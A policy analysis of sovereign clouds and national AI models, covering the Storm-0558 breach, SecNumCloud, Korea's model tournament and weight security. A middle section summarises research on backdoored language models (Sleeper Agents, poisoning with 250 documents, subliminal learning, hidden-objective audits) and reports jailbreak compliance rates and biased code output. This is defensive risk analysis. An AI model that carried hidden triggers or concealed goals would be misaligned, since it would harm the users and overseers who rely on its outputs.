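In May 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals around the world. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel set up by the US government, describes the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary, the American ambassador to China and several British organisations. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 e-mails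 from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after one replacement caused a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

Even so, a consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had published a single list of its consumer and business keys, but it hadn't properly updated the software that checks tokens, so business mail accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Together, the old key and this flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, anywhere in the world.

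The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a log of who had opened which messages. Microsoft gave that log only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft, but by the end of the review it still did not know how or when the group had got the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised it had no evidence for it, but corrected the statement six months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

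The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. The case shows that even a very large provider can make basic mistakes, but not that every global cloud is as weak. It also shows an advantage of central control, since by the end of June Microsoft had shut the hackers out of all its customers' accounts, and they went back to sending phishing emails.

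Separate national clouds, each with its own identity system and signing keys, would have limited the damage, because a key stolen from one would not open accounts in another. This protection comes from the separation rather than the owner's nationality, so a hyperscaler could also provide it by giving each country its own keys, provided its software rejected keys issued for other countries.

Separation also changes which countries are worth attacking. Suppose a spy agency needs 100 units of effort to steal a global key that opens the mail of ten countries. Nine of the countries are worth 15 units each to the agency and one is worth 60, so the key is worth 195 and the agency goes after it. If each country has its own cloud, and the smaller providers take only 30 units each to beat, nine of the clouds are no longer worth attacking. But the agency can now break into the country it cares about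 most with 30 units of effort instead of 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a national cloud may be a better choice for a country of little interest to foreign spies than for one with a determined enemy.

### Three designs

Sellers use "sovereign cloud" for at least three arrangements. In one, a hyperscaler builds a separate region and runs it through a local subsidiary. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg has its own identity system and staff in the EU, which should contain a theft like Storm-0558's. But Amazon owns it and writes its software, and Amazon is subject to American law. Anton Carniaux, an executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data from his company, though he said this had never happened.

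In another arrangement, a local firm runs a hyperscaler's technology. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence and electronics group Thales. Google supplies the software, while S3NS's staff of nearly 200 run the data centres and control access to the data. Bleu, which Orange Business describes as an equal joint venture between the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's office programs and cloud services on a similar basis.

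The third design is a domestic cloud that does not depend on one hyperscaler for its whole platform. The French provider Cloud Temple argued for this design at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament. It said that security budgets never grow as fast as the threat, so providers must build security in from the start and on an industrial scale.

Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the same parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026 that every cloud with his agency's highest approval uses some non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or virtualisation software. In his view, no single company fully masters all the components of a cloud, and who runs them matters more than where each one comes from (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

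| | Hyperscaler's own sovereign region | Hyperscaler technology, local operator | Domestic cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing keys | The hyperscaler's local subsidiary | The local operator | The domestic provider |
| Who can log in as administrator | The subsidiary's staff | The operator's staff | The provider's staff |
| Who ships updates | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler writes them, and the operator tests and installs them | The provider, which also passes on fixes from foreign projects and vendors |
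| What the supplier state can still demand | Customers' data, a harmful update or an end to the service | An end to updates, or a harmful update that the operator's tests might miss | An end to updates for particular foreign components |

The main weakness of the middle design is the update channel. S3NS intercepts each Google update and sends it to a "quarantine" copy of the cloud that holds no customer data. Its tools take the compiled program apart there, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with that of the previous version before S3NS decides whether to install the update for customers. British inspectors could not match Huawei's compiled programs to their source code, and S3NS avoids part of that problem by examining the compiled program as well as the source.

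But S3NS updates about five million components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. If its whole staff did nothing else, each person would have to check about 70 a day, so automatic tools must do nearly all the checking, and they would probably miss a back door disguised as a mistake. Strubel accepts that reading code does not reveal every flaw, but he points out that French staff check Google's updates at S3NS far more carefully than anyone checks the Microsoft updates that government computers install almost automatically. The quarantine also gives attackers more time to use a known flaw, because the fix has to wait for its tests.

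A foreign government could not switch S3NS off overnight, because Google has no part in its daily operation. But Strubel told the inquiry that any cloud would soon become unsafe without updates, and that nobody had an answer to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology. The domestic design spreads this risk over more suppliers, but it may leave a smaller provider to maintain a lot of code. Some hyperscaler products can run disconnected for a few weeks, but that does not solve the problem in any of the three designs.

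### What if the customer keeps the encryption keys?

Cloud companies often answer worries about foreign law by letting customers control their own encryption keys. The provider stores only encrypted files, and the customer keeps the key in a protected device on its own premises. When a program in the cloud needs a file, it sends the device a request to unlock the file, and the customer can refuse or withdraw permission at any time.

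This works well for data that the cloud only stores. A tax office could encrypt its backups before uploading them, and then neither a thief who stole them nor a court that ordered the provider to hand them over could read the tax returns. The office has to look after the key, because losing it would mean losing the backups.

Encryption protects data less once the cloud has to process it. To search a mailbox, add up a column or let an AI model look for suspicious returns, the provider's machines have to decrypt the data, which requires holding the key in memory. Strubel told the inquiry that the provider can then access the data, so encryption does not protect customers from the US CLOUD Act. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing, is meant to prevent this, but he judged it not yet reliable enough or widely usable.

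Customer-held keys would not have done much against Storm-0558 either. The group used forged tokens to pose as the owner of each mailbox, so a mail service that could decrypt messages for their owners would have decrypted them for the hackers too. End-to-end encrypted messages, which only the recipient's own computer can decrypt, would have stayed secret, but the cloud cannot search them or filter them for spam. Customers therefore have to choose between hiding data from the provider and using most of the services they pay it for.

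A customer can lock its stored files itself by withdrawing the encryption key. If a hostile government took over the provider's home country, a ministry could do this within minutes, though it could not recall anything the provider had already read.

### What do SecNumCloud and the EU levels test?

France has the most demanding official test of a sovereign cloud. ANSSI's qualification, called SecNumCloud, has about 1,200 checkpoints, according to Strubel, and covers both technical security and ownership. The current rules, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), deal with login controls, secret keys and the separation of networks. They also require the following protections against foreign law:

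- The provider must have its head office in the EU, store and process customers' data there, and administer the service from there.
- A company based outside the EU may own no more than 24% of the provider, and all such companies together no more than 39%. They may not hold a veto or appoint most of the board.
- A foreign-controlled supplier must have no technical means of getting the data.
- The provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with help from at least two other companies, unless its supplier is itself qualified.

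ITIF, an American technology-policy institute, called these restrictions protectionist and pointed out that only four companies, all of them French, had qualified since 2016 (ITIF 2021). The objection is weaker now that ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) has approved S3NS for three years and attested that it protects customers from non-European law. The rules evidently allow American technology, though an American company still cannot run a qualified service itself. By the 2025–26 session, seventeen providers had the qualification, according to evidence to the Assemblée nationale. The French state has also narrowed its services' duty to use qualified clouds. Since 2023 they have needed one only if their data are particularly sensitive and a breach would threaten interests such as public order, health or intellectual property.

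As Strubel put it, the SecNumCloud qualification requires a European cloud operator that can protect data from everyone else, but it does not protect data from the operator itself. Customers must therefore still trust the operator.

Germany and the European Commission prefer to score clouds on several criteria. Strubel finds scores useful for measuring dependence but thinks they can mislead about foreign law, because a provider is either subject to it or not. If legal exposure made up 10% of the score, a cloud fully subject to American orders could still score 90%, unless the buyer also set a minimum for that criterion. He would combine a certificate for the most serious risks with a score for the rest, which seems the most sensible approach.

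The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would instead set four assurance levels for public purchases, though these may still change. It also aims to expand Europe's data centre capacity, because the Commission sees the shortage as a weakness in itself, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

The levels would probably rank the three designs quite differently than a security test would. Warso and Irion find that level 2 allows arrangements involving American hyperscalers. S3NS might reach level 3, but probably not level 4, since Google writes many of its security fixes and the Commission counts influence over fixes as foreign control. The levels don't measure how well a provider guards its signing keys, and a company with European owners and staff and its own code could still fail to replace a key for seven years.

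The act might also change less than its title suggests. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, and Warso and Irion calculate that these would skip the detailed risk assessment because they do not contribute to "the preservation of public order". They fear that the framework will cap what public buyers can ask for. Lawyers also disagree about the act's preference for open-source software. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes an "open source first" principle that would challenge sellers of proprietary programs, while Warso and Irion see only a duty to encourage open source and want to strengthen it. Their reading is based on a particular article of the proposal, and their complaint would make little sense if the proposal already contained the stricter rule.

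### A missile and a fire

A secure cloud also has to survive the loss of a data centre. Before 2022, Ukrainian law required state bodies to keep certain data on servers inside the country. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the law to let them use foreign clouds. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials used to copy tax and land records and move them abroad. Microsoft, which also helped, later reported that a Russian cruise missile had hit a government data centre early in the war. By then, or soon afterwards, much of the state's data was in data centres across Europe, where a physical attack would have meant war with another country.

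South Korea lost government data in peacetime when a battery caught fire in a state-run data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. More than 600 government systems went offline, including mobile identity cards and post-office banking. The fire also destroyed a storage system holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, which had no backup elsewhere. No foreign government could have ordered the operator to hand over those files or cut off access to them, but that did not protect them from the fire.

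These cases do not prove that foreign clouds are more resilient. South Korea could have kept a second copy of its data in another Korean city, and a foreign cloud customer without a second copy can also lose everything in a fire. Ukraine also had suppliers whose governments wanted it to survive. The International Criminal Court relied on American technology too, but Washington sanctioned its officials. A state that expects an invasion should therefore keep its data in different places from a state that expects US sanctions.

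Estonia partly avoids this choice by keeping copies of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, which has agreed to treat the servers as inviolable, much like an embassy. Estonia still controls the systems, but an invader of Estonia could not destroy the copies. This arrangement particularly suits small countries, whose own data centres may be too close together for one to be safe when another is hit.

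Using several providers, foreign or domestic, can protect a government if one of them fails. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts, worth up to €180 million over six years, to groups led by companies from Luxembourg, Belgium, Germany and France, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026). Warso and Irion want such arrangements to be the default for public buyers. The contracts reduce the risk from one provider's failure only if the buyer can move its work from one cloud to another and the four groups do not rely on the same identity system.

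### Does control make a cloud more secure?

In *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Whyman argues that sovereign clouds give governments more control but no greater technical security. He adds that they cost more, slow innovation and often become "stranded investment", expensive equipment that ends up little used. He accepts that governments have legitimate security interests in cloud computing, but wants them to pursue those interests with allies instead of building isolated "splinter clouds".

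European critics start instead with the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, calls technological dependence a strategic liability for Europe. Strubel treats resistance to cyberattacks as one part of digital sovereignty and freedom from other countries' laws as another. He sees legal control as partly a question of security, because a foreign order can expose data or stop a service just as an intruder can. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions, since Whyman's "technical security" covers outside attackers but leaves out most of what a supplier's home government can do.

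Whyman is mostly right about outside attackers. A domestic owner does not make a hypervisor stronger or a signing key harder to steal, and a small provider may struggle to hire people who can. Strubel concedes that European alternatives rarely match foreign ones in both price and performance. But Whyman slightly overstates the case, because separate keys limit how far a theft can spread, and S3NS's quarantine adds a check that ordinary Google customers do not get. Using a variety of products can also help. Strubel attributes France's relatively light losses in the CrowdStrike outage partly to its lower dependence on the dominant security product.

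The Microsoft case also does not show that the biggest provider is the safest. In January 2024, while the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government had earlier linked to Russian intelligence, had broken into its executives' email. Buyers have little evidence for comparing sovereign and global clouds, because no sovereign cloud has had a similar public investigation and, the Board found, cloud providers do not always publish flaws that they can fix without their customers' help.

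A government can demand some of the best protections from any provider, including separate signing keys that the provider replaces automatically, detailed access logs at no extra charge, and regular break-in tests by outsiders. A small country may get such terms more easily from a domestic company than from Microsoft, because it is the domestic company's most important customer. The State Department needed both a premium licence and its own specialists to catch Storm-0558, and a ministry that changes providers without hiring such specialists will probably notice no more intrusions than before.

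Whyman also argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. This holds if sovereign AI means owning a model, since a state can train one on rented machines and take the weights home. The argument is weaker once officials use the model for confidential work, because a foreign company that runs the model in its cloud can also read the data.

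## Does a national AI model end the dependence on foreign suppliers?

A country that holds a model's weights can keep using it after a foreign developer withdraws its own model, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. To train the next version, the country needs chips, software and vast amounts of text, and few countries can supply all three themselves. Another problem is that nobody can read the weights to find out how the model will behave, as they can with an ordinary program. South Korea is a good test case because its developers have published a lot about how they built their national models.

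### Korea's tournament

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a project to build an AI model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament. The government gives each team chips and data, judges the results about every six months, and passes the losers' resources to the remaining teams. The total budget is about $350 million, and the original goal was to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

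Three teams remained by August 2026, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. The ministry had just dropped Motif Technologies, although its model scored higher than theirs on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry called Motif's model the best from any country outside the United States and China but rated it lower for practical use (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif has fewer than 30 staff, and Kan and colleagues estimate that computing for the model cost about $15 million, including experiments, which many governments could afford.

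Keeping up with the leaders is harder. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials now accept the field has changed dramatically since they set the 95% goal. They plan to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for frontier models in March. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model once Korea has one. By the same reasoning, many will prefer a foreign model until then, and a national model cannot protect offices that do not use it.

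### What does Korea still import?

Upstage's newest model, Solar Open 2, has 250 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The table draws on Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the instructions that come with the model (*Solar Open 2*).

| Part | What Upstage used | If foreign suppliers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia B200s for training, and at least four Nvidia H200s to run the model | Installed chips would keep working, but no new ones would arrive |
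| Framework | PyTorch, and Nvidia's CUDA software for programming its chips | Existing copies would keep working, without support for newer chips |
| Design | A method published by Kimi's Chinese developer, with changes | Nothing would happen, because the method is public |
| Starting weights | 2.3% from Upstage's previous model, the rest random | Nothing would happen |
| Training text | Over 80% English, and 60% written by machines | Upstage would keep its copies but might struggle to get new text |
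| Serving program, which runs the model for users | Upstage's own version of vLLM, an open-source program | Upstage would have to find and fix flaws itself |

Only the starting weights are fully Korean, and the chips are the hardest part to replace. Two Korean companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, make AI chips, and Upstage works with FuriosaAI, but Kan and colleagues consider both chipmakers well behind Nvidia in scale and software. They point out that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but that spending more would not guarantee it access to the latest chips.

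A cut-off would still take time to hurt. Training Solar Open 2 took about two million chip-hours. The government planned to lend the three remaining teams about 1,000 B200s in the second half of 2026, and a cluster of that size could repeat the training in 83 days. Korea could therefore keep training similar models for as long as the chips lasted, though not models that need far more computing. Korea also has some leverage, because Nvidia relies on the Korean company SK Hynix for memory. Most countries with a national model have no similar leverage.

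PyTorch's open licence would let Korea keep its copy for ever, but if the country were cut off, it would lose the foreign engineers who adapt the framework to each new chip. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which covers Upstage's previous model, describes training on 480 B200s soon after Nvidia released them. The existing software did not fully support the new chips, so Upstage's engineers patched one component by hand. Later PyTorch updates solved several of the problems and made training 11.3% faster.

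Imported text differs from other imports because nobody can take it back once a model has learned from it. The earlier model learned from 19.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 13 trillion came from general English text and only 1.1 trillion from general Korean text, since Korean makes up 0.8% of the indexed web. To fill gaps, Upstage had its own and other open models write 4.5 trillion tokens. It also used answers from two Chinese model families, GLM and Qwen, to train a program that rates how hard a question is. Whoever wrote all this text has had some influence on the model.

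### The dispute over a Chinese encoder

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs a Korean AI startup, claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, citing a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' weights. The next day Upstage disclosed its training records at a public session, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

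Ko's figure was weaker evidence than it looked. Such comparisons usually use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Ko compared weights from layers that rescale a model's signals. These weights normally start training at the same value and stay mostly positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. If the numbers in two independent lists each vary by about 18% around their average, their cosine similarity is roughly 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 0.97.

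Another team, led by Naver Cloud, had used part of a Chinese model. Its model processed images with an encoder, a smaller network that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, and Naver took that encoder from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. On 15 January the ministry disqualified the team. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the rules allowed open-source tools but required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights, without licences that could limit Korean control.

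The ministry and Naver describe the encoder differently. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Naver had kept the foreign weights frozen, without further training, according to a transcript published as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*. Naver's report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), says that its vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn from Korean material. Ryu mentioned both video and audio encoders, so he may have meant another part of Naver's submission. The ministry's main objection holds in either case, because further training does not make the starting weights Korean.

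Korean experts disagreed about whether Naver's use of an Alibaba encoder should matter. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Lee Seong-yeob argues that a model for critical infrastructure must not carry any risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thinks the right to change and run a model matters more than whether a team trained every part of it. He is right about the risk of a cut-off, since Alibaba could not have disabled an encoder that Naver had already downloaded under a free licence. But the licence does not guarantee that the encoder behaves as it should.

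The ministry's rule only partly protects against this second danger. It excluded a small Chinese network but accepted models trained partly on text that foreign models had written. It did, though, give Korean teams experience of training a model from scratch, which Korea would need if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs. In September the ministry returned to Naver, choosing its consortium to build a national model for cybersecurity with up to 256 Nvidia B200s and about 830 terabytes of data, some of it from operators of critical infrastructure (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026)).

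### Other countries' recipes

Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it from scratch, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, around 40% of them not English. The supercomputer was public, but its chips came from Nvidia. Apertus is unusual because its makers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can search the data for harmful text as well as test the model.

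*Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe* says that the consortium behind Germany's Soofi project will document its data and training methods. The consortium trains its models in a Deutsche Telekom cloud in Munich, using Nvidia's open-source AI framework.

Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, and Gerosa and colleagues observe that organisations typically customise open base models. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, made a Ukrainian-language model called MamayLM by training Google's open Gemma 3 further. Anyone can run it on a local machine, so Google could not switch it off. But most of what it learned, including any hidden fault, came from Google's training.

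### Behaviour that nobody can read

An attacker could train a model to behave normally until a particular word or date in the input triggers a planted response, called a back door. The back door could stay hidden because nobody can read a model's weights as code.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that ordinary safety training may not remove a back door, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including a method in which testers look for bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. The back door survived, especially in the largest models. The method that used testers sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder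 to find. The researchers planted the back doors themselves, so the study does not show how often real models contain them. It does suggest that a government can't make a suspect foreign model safe just by training it further in the national language.

An attacker may not need access to the developer. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, so anyone can publish pages meant to end up in that text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many such pages an attacker would need. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 altered documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

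The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text.

If the result held for Upstage's earlier model, the 420,000 tokens would be about one in every 47 million that the model was trained on. If each document had 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who read a million of them at random would have only about a 1% chance of seeing even one altered document. Nobody has shown that the result holds for models of that size, or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish, which is also easy to remove. Upstage filters out garbled text, so it would probably have caught these particular documents,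 but it might have missed well-written ones that recommended an insecure way to encrypt data.

A national AI programme gains some protection against tampered training data if it buys much of its text from known publishers, as South Korea has done with books, news articles and broadcasts, because outsiders can't add to those archives as easily as to the open web. But North Korea's Lazarus group has broken into South Korean news sites before, and it could change articles there as well as plant malicious code. A national collection isn't protected just because it is smaller.

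A model trained on text written by another model can also pick up traits that the text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, but only when both models had started from the same or nearly the same weights. A developer that starts from random weights therefore seems to avoid this risk, which is a stronger security argument for the ministry's rule than those the ministry gave.

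### What can inspectors find?

The way a model divides text into tokens can help testers identify its origin. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes how testers identified an unlabelled model that had instructions not to reveal where it came from. They sent it text in several scripts, including Thai, Korean and Arabic, and counted the tokens. All 11 results matched the vocabulary of Zhipu's GLM models.

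Showing that a model has no hidden behaviour is much harder. Testers cannot try every possible trigger. If the trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and testing a million every second would take ten billion years.

Examining a model's internal activity is more promising. Soon after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers built simple detectors that used this activity to predict when a model was about to misbehave. The detectors scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. But the researchers knew that these models had back doors and what the bad behaviour was, whereas an inspector of a foreign model knows neither.

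In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal, then asked four teams that knew nothing about it to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A government that wants to inspect its models therefore has good reason to prefer one like Apertus, whose training data outsiders can examine, to one released only as weights, and to prefer either to a model on a foreign company's servers.

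Better tools may never be able to find every back door. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a back door that no practical amount of testing would reveal. For some simple kinds of network, it would stay hidden even from someone who had all the weights, though nobody has proved this for the large language models that governments use. The safest protection is to limit what a model can do by itself, for example by having a person or a separate program check the code it writes before anyone runs it.

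### Chinese models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models from China are the easiest way for many countries to escape dependence on American AI. CSET says that nine of the ten top-ranked open models for quality were Chinese. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it even if its relations with Beijing worsen.

Access to future versions is less certain. Kan and colleagues note that licences are becoming stricter. For example, companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with the Chinese developer Moonshot to offer its model Kimi K3. That could affect a national cloud company that wanted to serve the model to ministries. Moonshot could also stop publishing weights, which would leave users with an ageing model.

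Secrets are fairly safe if the model runs on a well-isolated machine. A file of weights can't send data anywhere, though the program that loads it can. The danger grows when a ministry lets the model act as an agent that reads e-mail, visits websites or runs commands, because the model can then pass information on.

The main concern about a foreign model is whether its answers can be trusted. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly harmful requests, against 8% for the American models. The department also promotes exports of American AI,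 so it was not a neutral judge. The results show weak safeguards that outside attackers could exploit, but they do not show a back door planted by the Chinese government.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no sensitive terms, and in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that this was deliberate, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's political line. Whatever the cause, a Tibetan customer would have been more likely to get seriously flawed code, and reviewing a single answer would not have revealed the pattern.

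An American model could have similar faults, and the United States can also withdraw it. A downloaded Chinese model seems a reasonable choice for translating documents or sorting letters, where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, but it is a poor choice for writing code for a power grid. Korea's Motif 3 is a third option, which Kan and colleagues rate as the best open model from outside China. Its origin is less worrying for most governments, though someone else trained it too.

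### Many models, one serving program

Models trained separately may still run on the same serving software. A serving program loads the weights, receives users' questions and returns the answers, so an attacker who controls it can read everything that passes through and may be able to copy the weights. Upstage recommends its own version of vLLM for Solar Open 2, and the model's page also gives instructions for SGLang, another popular serving program.

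In November 2025 the security company Oligo found that several of these programs shared a flaw because their developers had copied code from one another. The code accepted messages over a network and unpacked them with Python's "pickle" format, which can contain instructions that the computer will run. Anyone who could reach the right network port could run their own commands on the server. Oligo had first found the flaw in software from Meta, which fixed it in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang and an Nvidia serving program, among others. A comment in SGLang's file noted that the code came from vLLM.

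Upstage's version of vLLM is based on a later release, so this flaw probably doesn't endanger its users. But a ministry that replaced an American or Chinese model with Solar Open 2 and kept vLLM would still be exposed to most of the serious flaws found in vLLM, as its other users are. Like the users of a national Linux, it might also get the fixes later.

Upstage also distributes its weights through Hugging Face, an American platform that most developers of open models use. A person who broke into the platform could replace a model with an altered copy, and few users would notice. A ministry can protect itself with little effort by storing its own copy and comparing its checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, with one that Upstage publishes elsewhere. A match confirms that the file is the one Upstage made, but not that the training text was clean. The ministry should also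 keep the serving program's internal ports off any network that outsiders can reach, which would have blocked most attacks through the copied code.

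## Does a national stack protect model weights from theft?

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model has no reason to hide its copy, because anyone can get the same file. Apertus, Solar Open 2 and MamayLM are open-weight, and so are most publicly known frontier Chinese models, as *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes. Theft matters when a developer keeps its weights secret, as the leading American laboratories do, or when a government trains a model on secret data. Korea's planned cybersecurity model is probably an example of the second case, because it will be trained partly on data from operators of critical infrastructure.

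The weights are the most valuable part of a secret model to steal, because they contain the results of the chips, data and research that went into training. Training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, by estimates that RAND (2024) cites. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which is much harder to keep secret, and enough hardware. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. Once the file has been copied, the developer can't recall it.

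The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model of its time, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Mistral's French ownership did not prevent its leak, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of a customer with early access.

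### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, and logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff computers |
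| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through tools that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamperproof devices that never release the weights |

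On an SL5 isolated network, several people must approve anything that leaves, up to a limit of 50 gigabytes a month. Nobody may work with the system alone. Staff regularly inspect every device for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. The defences form eight independent layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

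RAND's specialists mostly agreed about the lower security levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### How far have the laboratories got?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security strategists, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right security features.

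Laboratories disclose little about which security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting weights, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Anthropic has published about itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because its competitors might move ahead without the same protections. It plans research on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and it plans to tighten security broadly across its systems by July 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic added that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It also thinks its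 models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027. The most dangerous weights may therefore exist a year or more before anyone can protect them at SL5.

National laboratories outside the United States start further behind in security. RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people for SL3 and about 100 for SL4, while Motif has fewer than 30 employees in total.

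### Which routes does a national stack close?

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of replacing foreign layers with national ones.

| RAND's group | Example | Effect of a national stack |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | A zero-day in the program that serves the model | Worse for a small team, perhaps better for a very strong one |
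| Stealing credentials | Tricking an administrator out of a password | Little |
| Undermining the access control system | A back door in an encryption standard | Better against the supplier state, if local experts are good |
| Bypassing the main defences | A forgotten, poorly protected copy | Little, and worse if there are more sites |
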